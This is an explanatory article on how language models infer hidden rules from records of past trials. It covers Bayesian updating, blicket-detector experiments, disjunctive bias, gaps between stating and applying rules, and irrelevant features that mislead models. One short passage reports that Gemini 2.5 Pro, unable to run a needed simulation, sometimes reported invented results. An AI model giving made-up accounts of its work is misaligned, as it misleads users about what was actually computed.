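# How language models infer hidden rules from past trials, and how irrelevant features mislead them

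## The task: working out a rule from a record of outcomes

Rule induction is the task of finding a general rule from particular results. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1950s, typically by showing them simple objects, some of which fit an unstated rule, and asking them to sort new ones. Researchers now set similar tasks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They do so partly because a language model that runs software or plans experiments often has a log of earlier attempts but no manual, so it chooses its next step based on how it interprets the log.

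### A machine and four objects

Suppose a model receives this text:

> A machine starts when the right kind of object goes into its tray. One result in ten, chosen at random, is reversed. These are the results so far:
>
> red metal cube: success
> red metal ball: success
> blue wood ball: failure
> blue wood cube: failure
>
> What kind of object starts the machine?

Each line of results records one trial, which consists of a situation (the object at hand), an action (putting it in the tray) and the outcome. The four trials together are the history. The hidden rule is the relation between objects and outcomes, which the text never gives. Colour, material and shape are features. A surface cue is a noticeable feature that plays no part in the hidden rule. If the machine responds to metal, for example, redness is a surface cue that is easy to mistake for part of the rule.

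The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it reads, and whatever it works out about the machine comes from the input. This is called in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines it broadly as using earlier observations in a sequence to support later predictions or decisions. Under this definition, following an instruction or working out what a pronoun refers to also counts. Inferring a rule from trials is a narrower and more demanding case.

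### The ideal learner

How sure should a reader of those four results be of any answer? Probability theory gives an exact reply, provided that someone first settles which rules are in the running, how plausible each one is beforehand and how often outcomes come out wrong. A candidate rule that predicts the outcome of each trial is a hypothesis, written h. Its prior, P(h), is its plausibility before any trial. Its posterior, P(h | history), is its plausibility once the history has come in. Bayes' rule connects the two:

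P(h | history) ∝ P(h) × ∏ P(outcome | trial, h)

The formula multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual outcome of every trial (the sign ∏ stands for this repeated multiplication). The sign ∝ means that each result must still be divided by the total for all hypotheses, so that the posteriors add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) judges language models against the same formula. The formula assumes that the rule stays the same and that an error on one trial does not affect the next, so the order of the trials makes no difference.

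The formula is a standard for judging a model's answers, and a model might meet it using a different method. Researchers still disagree about how models infer the rule. *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* describes two main camps. One holds that the model identifies a task it already met in training, in a way that resembles applying Bayes' rule. The other holds that the model runs something like a small training process while it reads.

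For the machine, we consider six hypotheses, each naming the one feature that brings success: red, blue, metal, wood, cube, or ball. Each has a prior of one sixth. Because one result in ten is reversed, a hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to an outcome it predicted and 0.1 to the opposite, and we multiply these probabilities across the four outcomes. "Red" and "metal" each predict all four correctly, which gives 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. "Cube" and "ball" each get two right and two wrong, which gives 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081. "Blue" and "wood" get all four wrong, which gives 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The equal priors cancel, so dividing each product by the sum of all six, 1.3286, gives the posteriors in the middle column below.

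| Hypothesis | Product over four trials | Posterior after four trials | Posterior after a red wood cube fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6561 | 0.494 | 0.099 |
| metal | 0.6561 | 0.494 | 0.889 |
| cube | 0.0081 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| ball | 0.0081 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| blue | 0.0001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| wood | 0.0001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

"Red" and "metal" tie at about 0.49, and the history can't separate them because every red object in it was metal and every metal object was red. Features that always vary together are confounded. After a hundred more red metal and blue wood objects, the two hypotheses would still be tied, since each new trial multiplies both by the same number. A model that confidently answers "red" at this point is guessing, even if red later turns out to be right.

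Only a diagnostic trial, one on which the competing hypotheses predict different outcomes, can break the tie. More trials on which they agree would not help. For example, "red" predicts that a red wood cube will succeed, and "metal" predicts that it will fail. The cube fails, so the probability of "red" is multiplied by 0.1 and that of "metal" by 0.9. After normalization, they are about 0.10 and 0.89.

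The probability of 0.89 depends on the list of six hypotheses, because even an ideal learner weighs only the rules it has considered. If the list included a seventh hypothesis with the same prior, that an object must be both red and metal (a conjunctive rule, which needs several causes together), it would predict all five outcomes as well as "metal" does. Each of the two would then have a probability of about 0.47 until somebody tried a blue metal object.

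A learner with a different prior might begin by thinking red three times as likely as metal, perhaps because colour has often mattered elsewhere. The first four trials favour neither rule, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 for red. The failed red wood cube then multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which makes them 3 to 1 for metal. A learner with an even prior would be at 9 to 1 for metal. Both learners have updated correctly and now favour metal, but with different confidence. A learner who started at 100 to 1 for red would still lean towards red after two such failures and would switch to metal only after the third.

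### Telling the sources of error apart

A model that answers "red" when the machine responds to metal may therefore have seen a history that fit both rules, started with a skewed prior, or barely updated when the red wood cube failed to set off the machine. All three produce the same wrong answer, so a good test has to be designed to tell them apart.

The test's designer has to rule out undecidable histories. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit requirement in a text game where a warrior must work out, from accounts of past fights, which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. In the paper's example of a history that fails the requirement, a large red weapon defeats a ranger who is also a prophet, and a short purple one defeats a captain who is also a chirurgeon. "Ranger" might account for the size, the colour, or neither. As in the red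 and metal example, the solution is to include pairs in which one attribute changes while the other stays fixed, and the game's demonstrations do so.

Another safeguard is to give the same history to a statistical method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, asked seven model configurations, including GPT-5, to identify the strategies of two rock-paper-scissors players from 100 to 1,000 rounds of play. A simple procedure that picks the candidate strategy that makes the observed moves most probable was right every time, at every length. The models made mistakes, and longer histories did not improve their identification. Since the procedure succeeded on the same histories, the models' mistakes came from faulty inference rather than a lack of evidence.

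Separating a skewed prior from poor updating requires a more artificial setup. Filbry and colleagues had models classify fictional proteins, with eight classes in each world, from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior for each class and the exact probabilities linking classes to results, so any departure from the correct posterior had to come from the updating. In these tests, published in October 2026, five open-weight models (models that anyone may download) answered without working through intermediate steps, and their posteriors were far from correct after only a few experiments. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. This hurt their final success rates, which were at least 30% below those of an ideal learner choosing its own experiments.

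With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. A harder version of the task used probabilities that cannot be calculated with a simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and in some cases it reported invented results. Once it could execute code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal learner.

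Earlier work attributed more of the error to priors. In experiments with biased coins, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often started with a skewed expectation but then broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) adds that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more consistently. The difference between the tasks helps reconcile these findings with the protein results. A coin has one unknown quantity, whereas classifying a protein means working through several attributes, which a model that answers at once has no chance to do.

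So when a recent model that reasons before it answers is given the hypotheses and probabilities, bad arithmetic is no longer the first thing to suspect. But the text about the machine gives neither the hypotheses nor their priors, so the model must supply both. If its list omits the true rule, it will reach the wrong conclusion even if it updates its probabilities correctly.

### Four things a test may measure

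A tester can check whether a model has worked out the rule in four ways. The tester can ask it to predict the outcome of the next trial, ask it to state the rule in words, have it choose an action and score the result, or try it on new objects, especially ones that combine features in ways not found in the record. These tests seem to measure a single ability, and reports of results often treat them as if they do.

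A model can predict outcomes and act well without having found the correct rule. Suppose it concludes after four trials that red objects start the machine, when in fact metal ones do. It will still predict the outcome for every red metal or blue wood object as well as the noise allows. It can also start the machine with a red metal cube without learning which feature matters. The mistake appears only when someone asks for the rule or presents an object with one feature but not the other, such as a red wood cube.

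*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) used separate sets of test items to measure whether models could sort by a rule and whether they could state it. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, measured how much the two abilities can differ. They described objects by size, colour and shape, gave GPT-4 the correct labels for earlier sets of objects, and asked it to label a new set and state the rule. On rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4, by then an old model, labelled 93.4% of objects correctly in the last quarter of the task, about as well as people did. Its final statement of the rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of rules, compared with 82.4% for a program that applies Bayes' theorem to a library of logical concepts.

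GPT-4 seems to have been using the rules it stated, rather than knowing the true rules and wording them badly, because its labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3% of the time. Those rules were often approximations. For instance, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 arrived at "large and blue", which accounted for 85% of the labels it had seen. An approximation like this earns a good score only until the objects change.

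Similar mismatches turn up in puzzles where coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined the rules that models gave alongside their answers. When the grids were presented as text, about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 were based on a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain than it appears because roughly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary number that represented their colour. That rule fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong answer on the test grid.

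A single test grid often fails to reveal such a rule, so it is better to use many. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models three examples of each puzzle and then ten new inputs. In results from November 2026, Qwen3.5-27B, the best off-the-shelf model they tested, solved at least one input on 93.21% of puzzles and all ten on 23.17%. Its accuracy over all inputs was 63.48%. If it had either fully grasped or fully missed each rule, all three figures would have been about the same. If its errors had been independent, that accuracy would have led it to solve all ten inputs on only about 1% of puzzles. The actual 23.17% falls between these two cases, as one would expect from a model that often holds part of a rule, or a rule that works for some inputs. The puzzles themselves were not the main obstacle, since the models between them solved all ten inputs on 68.88%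 of puzzles.

A model that identifies the rule doesn't always apply it correctly. When Beger and colleagues presented the grids as images, o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of puzzles but the correct grid on only 29.2%. In rock-paper-scissors, Wang and colleagues looked at cases where a model had correctly identified a player whose next move followed strictly from earlier ones. DeepSeek Chat predicted that move correctly 66.7% of the time, and DeepSeek Reasoner 97.2%.

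A model's ability to identify a rule can differ from its ability to act on it. In the warrior game, GPT-5.4-mini did better when asked for the right item or procedure than when it had to carry out the steps. On tasks with a hidden procedure the gap was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, though not all of that gap reflects failure, because the score for acting also penalises wasted attempts. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better on those tasks by acting. Zheng and colleagues also found models that could hardly state a rule but acted with fair success. Copying a weapon from an earlier fight will sometimes work, particularly when there are few weapons to choose from. Children can also succeed without understanding. In a puzzle described in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 66% opened every box but only 15% went on to apply the true rule to new ones.

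For this reason, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model has learned about each of 43 small grid worlds by having it fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice a change in how the world works, and plan a route to a goal. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated decisions in areas such as finance and healthcare, and changes the hidden rule partway through. It scores models separately on choosing actions and on naming the features that matter. In its October 2026 results, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on naming the features (78.1% to 73.8%) but lower on choosing actions (52.9% to 61.9%), where random choice scores zero and perfect choice 100%.

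## Which rules models recover from a record, and which they miss

How often a model finds a hidden rule depends heavily on the rule's form. Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that developmental psychologists devised for young children and AI researchers later turned into text. The puzzle resembles the machine with the metal cubes, but the learner may also have to work out whether one object is enough or several must act together.

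### The blicket detector

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000. It is a box that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on top of it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so a child has to work out which ones they are by watching the machine. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) explains that the strange word and machine stop people from relying on what others have already taught them, such as the fact that a switch turns on a light.

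Later versions also hid the way blickets combine. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough to start the machine, while a conjunctive rule requires several together. Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about which kind of rule to expect. Someone who has seen one set of objects work only in pairs may expect the next set to work the same way.

In *Developmental differences in learning the forms of causal relationships*, Lucas, Gopnik and Griffiths (2010) used this carry-over to compare 32 children, aged about four and a half, with university students. Some participants first saw demonstrations that fitted a disjunctive rule, while others saw single objects fail and a pair succeed. Everyone then watched the same trials with three new objects, D, E and F. D and E each failed to start the machine alone, but D and F started it together. Only F is a blicket if one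 blicket is enough, but D and F both are if the machine needs two. Whether participants call D a blicket therefore shows which rule they have in mind.

After the conjunctive demonstrations, the children called D a blicket significantly more often than the students did. The students chose D more often after conjunctive demonstrations than after disjunctive ones, but the evidence influenced them less than it influenced the children. In an earlier experiment with the same design, adults rated D's chance of being a blicket at 3.08 out of 10 after conjunctive demonstrations and 0.23 after disjunctive ones. Both ratings are below 5, which meant "as likely as not".

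Lucas and colleagues put the difference down to priors, which they estimated with this formula for the chance that n blickets start the machine:

P(start | n blickets) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here b is the number of blickets at which the machine has a 50% chance of starting, and g sets how sharply the chance rises around that number. The priors that best fitted the students had an average g of 5.30 and an average b of 0.11. At those values, a single blicket starts the machine about 99% of the time. For the children, the averages were 1.45 and 0.85, at which one blicket starts the machine 55% of the time and two do so 84% of the time. The children were therefore much less sure than the students, before seeing any trials, that one blicket would be enough.

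The paper's explanation is that adults have met many causes that work alone. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers a second possibility, that young minds are inherently more flexible and exploratory but somewhat less efficient. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, both children and adults began by thinking combinations less likely, but the children were better at changing their minds. The same pattern appeared among low-income families in Peru.

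### ACRE and a verdict that did not last

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned the blicket task into 30,000 picture problems for computer vision systems. Each object has one of three shapes, one of two materials and one of eight colours, and no two objects in a problem share all three. The designers assigned these features at random, only to tell the objects apart, so if a red cube is a blicket, that is no reason to expect another red object to be one.

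Each problem shows six trials and asks whether the machine will be on, off or impossible to predict for some further set of objects. The rule is always disjunctive. Here is a history in the same style:

> grey metal cube: on
> cyan rubber cube: off
> grey metal cube and cyan rubber cube: on
> blue metal cylinder: off
> purple rubber cube and blue metal cylinder: on
> purple rubber cube and red metal cylinder: on

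ACRE has four types of question, and this history can illustrate them all:

| Question type | Object placed alone | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | grey metal cube | on | It started the machine alone. |
| Indirect | purple rubber cube | on | It never appeared alone, but the machine started when it joined the blue cylinder, which fails alone. |
| Screened-off | cyan rubber cube | off | The machine was on in one of its trials, but the grey cube accounts for that, and the cyan cube failed alone. |
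| Backward-blocked | red metal cylinder | undetermined | The machine was on in its only trial, but the purple cube is enough to explain that. |

A learner that only counts how often the machine was on when an object was present will be misled by the red cylinder, because the machine was on every time the cylinder was present. Most neural networks of 2021 seemed to rely on such counting and scored only slightly above chance. Hybrid systems that passed the objects to a separate reasoning module did better but still had difficulty with the backward-blocked questions.

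Two years later, *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) replaced the pictures with written descriptions. GPT-4 answered 27.2% of these problems correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Its score rose to 51.2% when number codes replaced the words. The highest score on the worded version, 37.1%, came from GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, which casts doubt on whether the test measured reasoning. Scoring was part of the problem, because any reply that was not one of the permitted answers counted as wrong. A model could therefore fall below chance by answering in the wrong form.

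Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, reran the worded version of these experiments with LLaMA2-7B, a small open model. It scored 26.4%, which is still poor but well above the 1.4% that Gendron and colleagues had reported. When Yun and colleagues retrained only the embedding layer, which turns each word into numbers before the rest of the network processes it, the model solved the problems almost perfectly. They think the network already had much of what the task required but needed its input in a more suitable form.

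A model trained on thousands of solved problems may have learned little beyond those problems. The paper's results on another family of puzzles, where the task is to find the missing shape in a pattern, partly support this concern. Practice on one variant helped the model learn related variants from fewer examples, but practice with randomly shuffled answers helped almost as much, so most of the benefit came from getting used to the symbols.

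Retraining changes a model's weights, so scores after retraining are weak evidence of what the model can infer from a record in its input. The same paper reports a more relevant score of 66.4% for GPT-4, which read captions of the ACRE pictures and was not retrained. Differences in prompts, scoring and model version probably explain much of the increase from 27.2%. All these models are now old, and newer ones may have trained on such puzzles, since *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training tasks, includes ACRE problems in text form.

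### Language models as players

ACRE does not hide whether the machine needs one blicket or several. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) also hid this, using a text game in which the model ran its own trials. The game describes a room with a machine and numbered objects that have no colours or shapes, so surface cues cannot cause the model's mistakes.

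In the exploration phase, the model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, one at a time, and sees whether the light is on. It has up to 32 steps and may stop early. In the question phase, it receives the full history and must say whether each object is a blicket. A game counts as a success only if every answer is right. Two of the four objects are blickets in the easier version, and two of the eight in the harder one.

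GX-Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemma 3 27B, which were current in early 2025. They tried several styles of prompt and three descriptions of the task, one of which defined a blicket mathematically. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse on conjunctive rules than on disjunctive ones. They did worst with eight objects and a conjunctive rule. The researchers call the preference for "any one is enough" a disjunctive bias.

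Conjunctive rules are not inherently harder than disjunctive ones. A program that always chose the most informative next step answered every question correctly under both kinds of rule. With eight objects, it needed an average of 12.7 steps for conjunctive rules and 14.6 for disjunctive ones.

The models' difficulties began with the trials they chose. Eight objects and two kinds of rule give 512 hypotheses. By the end of exploration, GPT-4o had narrowed these to an average of one or two when the rule was disjunctive, but only to about 40 when it was conjunctive. Moving objects at random left about 64. On conjunctive rules, o3-mini and o4-mini explored less efficiently at their higher reasoning settings than at their lower ones.

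GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether the models also misinterpreted evidence by giving them all the same ready-made trial histories, including the ideal program's, which rule out all but one hypothesis. On conjunctive rules, every model did better with the ideal program's trials than with GPT-4o's, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive rules than on disjunctive ones. Because the ideal program's trials contained enough evidence to identify the rule, the remaining errors came from inference.

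Two of the models' written explanations suggest how this happens. In one game, objects 2 and 5 both had to be on the machine for the light to come on. GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that object 2 had turned on the light alone, and concluded that 5 was not a blicket. In another, the blickets were 5 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 noted that the light came on when object 7 was added to the others and went off when 7 was removed, and it named 7 as the only cause. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that such explanations may not match the computation that produced the answer.

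### Are the models like adults?

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a text version of the old test with three new objects. Most models leaned towards the disjunctive reading even after conjunctive demonstrations, as adults do, whereas four-year-olds followed the demonstrations. The researchers suspect that models pick up the bias from text written mostly by adults, but they have not tested this, and models and adults can give similar answers through different processes.

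Their second comparison, of how models and children explore, is weaker evidence of bias. It draws on *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), in which 85 children aged four and five played freely with a virtual detector and three objects. Children who had seen demonstrations of both kinds of rule tried about 5.4 different combinations whether the new machine was conjunctive or disjunctive. The language models tried fewer combinations, and stopped sooner, when the rule was disjunctive.

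However, an unbiased learner might also stop sooner on a disjunctive machine, because it can need fewer trials to work out the answer. Suppose A and B are blickets, C is not, and the learner begins by testing each object alone. If the rule is disjunctive, A and B succeed and C fails, which is enough to identify both the rule and the blickets. If the rule is conjunctive, all three fail, and the learner needs one to three more trials to find the right pair.

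The advantage comes from starting with single objects. A learner who starts with pairs can identify a conjunctive rule in three trials, by seeing A and B succeed together and the other two pairs fail. On a disjunctive machine, all three pairs would succeed, and the learner would have more left to find out. This is why neither kind of rule was much harder than the other for the ideal program.

### Listing hypotheses and striking them out

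If a model's prior makes it favour disjunctive rules, one remedy is to make it consider other rules explicitly. GX-Chen and colleagues asked the model to write a set of different hypotheses as short computer programs. One program might turn on the light if object 1 or object 2 is present, and another only if objects 0 and 7 are both present. Each hypothesis gets equal weight, regardless of how likely the model would have been to generate it first.

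The system then runs every program on the history and discards any that gets a past outcome wrong. It shows the model the remaining programs, and the model chooses an action meant to disprove some of them. If none remain, the model writes a new batch. In the question phase, the system shows the model both the remaining and the discarded programs.

With more hypotheses at the start, up to 96, the model explored better and answered more questions correctly, and the gap between conjunctive and disjunctive rules disappeared. Two things besides a flatter prior may have contributed. Ordinary code checked the hypotheses, so the model could no longer misremember a trial and keep a hypothesis that past trials had ruled out. The prompt also told the model to consider only rules that need one blicket or all of them, whereas the original instructions mentioned only "some hidden rule". That hint includes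 conjunctive rules, which the models had been neglecting. It can't explain why 96 hypotheses worked better than 16, since both versions included it, but it may explain part of the improvement over the unaided model.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) combined a language model that proposes rules with a statistical method that weighs them. The combination outperformed people on a rule-guessing game, while language models alone did worse than people. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models with less confirmation bias (the habit of testing mainly cases that fit the current guess) tended to do better on the blicket task.

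### Do newer models still show the bias?

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and with adults who could run their own trials. They called the special objects "nexioms" in case players had read about blickets. Each game had four objects, and in the models' games two were nexioms. Players tested any combinations they liked until they were ready to name the nexioms and choose between the two kinds of rule. Each model played 24 games per rule, and each of the 51 adults played one. The table gives the share of games in which the player got both the rule and the exact set of nexioms right.

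| Player | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

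Every model did worse on the conjunctive rule. The gap was large for five of the six models, but GPT-5's was only two games, which could easily be chance. The bias was therefore still common in the results published in June 2026, though GPT-5, the strongest model, showed little of it, at least with four objects. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may do better. The study didn't test any model with eight objects, where earlier models had the most trouble.

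GPT-5 also did better than the average adult on the conjunctive rule. The paper defines the "top" human players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. It stresses that even strong models generally fall short of this group. In the conjunctive games it solved, GPT-5 ran an average of 10.4 trials, slightly fewer than the 11.2 for adults who succeeded.

DeepSeek Reasoner's results are the most puzzling. It scored perfectly on one rule but solved only a third of the games on the other. In the 2025 study, the DeepSeek model of the same name inferred conjunctive rules almost perfectly from trials chosen by the ideal program. The company reuses the name, so the two studies may have tested different versions, but together they suggest that this model's main difficulty is choosing which trials to run.

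The adults' results change the older picture of human bias. Samiei and colleagues had one group choose their own trials and a second group watch those trials one by one. With a conjunctive rule, 69% of the active players identified the right objects, but only 45% of the watchers did so from the same evidence. A third group proposed trials but saw the outcomes of somebody else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Adults can find conjunctive rules, but they do much better when they see the result of each trial they choose.

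A model that reads a log, like the watchers, did not choose the trials. It is unclear whether the model has the same disadvantage, because all the models in this study ran their own trials. The 2025 results with ready-made histories suggest that, for models, the quality of the trials matters more than who chose them.

### Rules about features and rules about relations

Blicket games offer only two kinds of rule, while the sorting task of Loo and colleagues has 112 rules. GPT-4 labelled objects well in this task but often stated the wrong rule. Of the 112 rules, 34 concern the object itself and combine size, colour and shape with "and", "or", "not" and "one or the other but not both". The other 78 depend on comparisons with the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as a triangle" or "the largest circle".

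When GPT-4 only had to label objects, it got 98.7% right in the last quarter of the task for rules about the object itself, compared with 93.2% for people. For rules that depended on the other objects in the set, it got 73.7% right, compared with 79.2% for people. Gemma 7B, a much smaller open model, scored 96.9% on the first group of rules and 78.4% on the second. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores matter less now than the difference between the two groups of rules.

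GPT-4's final answer was wrong for all 78 rules that involved a comparison, while the Bayesian baseline found 22.7% of them. GPT-4's final rules combined features of the objects that had been positive so far and never used a comparison. It also did badly on rules of the form "one or the other but not both". For "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed the rule "circles that are either large and green or medium and yellow", which fitted 71% of the labels.

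People make mistakes on this task too, and a language model can learn to predict them. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on human participants' answers and then gave it new sequences of objects. Its predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in how many people said that an object fitted the rule, more than the best Bayesian models had explained. Its accuracy often dipped on the same objects as people's accuracy did. Training it on the correct labels instead made it more accurate, but it then explained only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules does not fully explain the close match to people.

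The trained model still matched people's answers on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of training, but most of these reused parts of rules it had already seen. Training made almost no difference on two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority. The trained model also never learned "the same colour as another object", which people did learn. The model matched people closely only after training on human answers, so the result does not show that an off-the-shelf model reasons about rules as people do.

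### Rules that depend on earlier moves

A rule can also relate an outcome to what came before it. In the rock-paper-scissors study by Wang and colleagues, some players drew their moves from fixed proportions, such as half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors. Others reacted, for example by copying the opponent's last move. In tests from April and July 2026, all seven model configurations were on average worse at identifying the reactive players than the fixed-proportion players, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.

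The evidence for a reactive player is, if anything, clearer. Someone who plays uniformly at random will match "copy the last move" ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts, and the models were given at least 100 rounds. The simple statistical procedure that identified every player also identified the reactive ones with higher confidence. But a model can find the rule only by comparing each move with the one before it.

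A model can miss such a rule and still seem to understand the player. Wang and colleagues examined 282 cases in which a model had picked the wrong strategy. In 41.8% of them, the wrong strategy produced almost the same overall mix of rock, paper and scissors as the right one, so checking only how often each move occurred would not have revealed the error.

Models had more trouble with rules that reach further back. DeepSeek Reasoner usually recognised players who responded to the last two rounds, but it struggled to continue their play without breaking the rule. In a separate task, models had to continue a string of As, Bs and Cs in which each letter's probabilities depended on one, two, four or eight earlier letters. Most made some use of the earlier letters when the rule depended on up to four of them, and did much worse when it depended on eight.

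With three letters there are 6,561 possible sequences of eight, and the longest history had only 2,048 letters, so most of those sequences could not appear even once. The lack of evidence explains only part of the models' difficulty. A simple counting method performed comparatively well on the same histories, and the models still struggled when the prompt gave them the full table of probabilities, so some of the difficulty lies in applying a long-range rule.

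### When a preference for simple rules is reasonable

A learner has to prefer some rules to others, because many rules will fit any short history. Lucas and colleagues treat the adult preference for disjunctive rules as learned from a world where single causes are common. This preference lets adults reach the usual answer quickly, but they need more evidence to reach an unusual one. Both disjunctive and conjunctive rules occur in real life. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a burglar alarm, which either an intruder or the wind may set off, and a heart attack, which may require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

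Three trials can give such a learner good reason to change its mind. Suppose that A fails alone, B fails alone, and the two succeed together. If A alone is the cause but works only nine times in ten, the probability of these outcomes is 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the machine needs both objects, and the pair also works nine times in ten, the probability is 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The trials therefore favour the pair by 10 to 1.

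A learner who began at 9 to 1 for the single cause should now be almost undecided, at 10 to 9 for the pair. If the same three trials are repeated with the same results, the odds for the pair become 100 to 9. So an adult who hesitates after one round of demonstrations may be reasoning well, particularly if machines sometimes fail. Someone who still insists on the single cause after several rounds either started with an extreme prior or has a poor grasp of the evidence.

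By this standard, it is reasonable for the models to guess that there is a single cause when the trials are ambiguous. GPT-4o's errors on the ideal program's histories are harder to excuse, because those trials had eliminated every hypothesis but one. The instructions did not rule out an unreliable machine, so a cautious reader might have allowed for a faulty trial, but that does not excuse reporting a result that never occurred.

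A preference for simplicity probably doesn't explain the models' bias toward disjunctive rules either. "A or B" is no simpler than "A and B". In the test with objects D, E and F, the disjunctive answer needs one blicket and the conjunctive answer needs two, so a preference for fewer causes would lead to the same choice as a preference for disjunctive rules. But the bias also appeared in the text games, which always had two blickets.

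GPT-4's rules in the sorting task were often needlessly long. For "small and blue" it gave "small blue circle, rectangle or triangle", which is correct but lists every possible shape. It seems to have favoured familiar components over short rules. Loo and colleagues suggest people may do something similar, and that psychologists may have overestimated the human preference for short rules.

A preference for single causes, whatever its source, does little harm when most failures have one cause. But when a failure requires two conditions together, this preference leads a model to attribute the failure to whichever condition changed last, as DeepSeek-R1 did with object 7.

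## How an irrelevant feature comes to be taken for the rule

A model that looks for a single cause may still pick the wrong one, because an irrelevant feature can accompany the relevant one in every past trial. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple case in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. A green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube. It answers "dax" if it uses shape and "fep" if it uses colour. The examples support both answers equally, as with the red metal cubes earlier.

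Whether a model uses colour or shape makes no difference while the two vary together. If the names follow shape, a model that uses colour will make its first mistake when a yellow cube or a green sphere appears, perhaps after hundreds of successes.

That first mistake is bad luck, because the model had to guess and nothing in the history favoured the other guess. Now suppose the history also includes a yellow cube named "dax". Colour alone no longer fits the trials, and a model that calls the next yellow cube a fep makes a real error, because it contradicts a trial it has just read. A green sphere could still be either, since "anything green or cubic is a dax" fits all three trials as well as "cubes are daxes" does.

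The models made one mistake of each kind on the grid puzzle from earlier, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule about sizes and colour numbers was implausible but fitted every demonstration. OpenAI's o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which, as Beger and colleagues point out, did not fit all the demonstrations.

Designers sometimes leave such choices open by accident. When Mondorf and colleagues checked their newly generated puzzles by hand, they found that 6.2% had either an inconsistent rule or examples that fit more than one rule. They corrected these puzzles before testing any model.

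### How GPT-3 broke ties

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured which feature a model follows when two fit equally well. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts in which two features always agreed. In one version, every text with the label "1" was a positive film review and every text with the label "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the label might stand for the sentiment or for the subject. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. For each feature h, they calculated:

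h-accuracy = (test texts where the model's answer matches h) / (all test texts)

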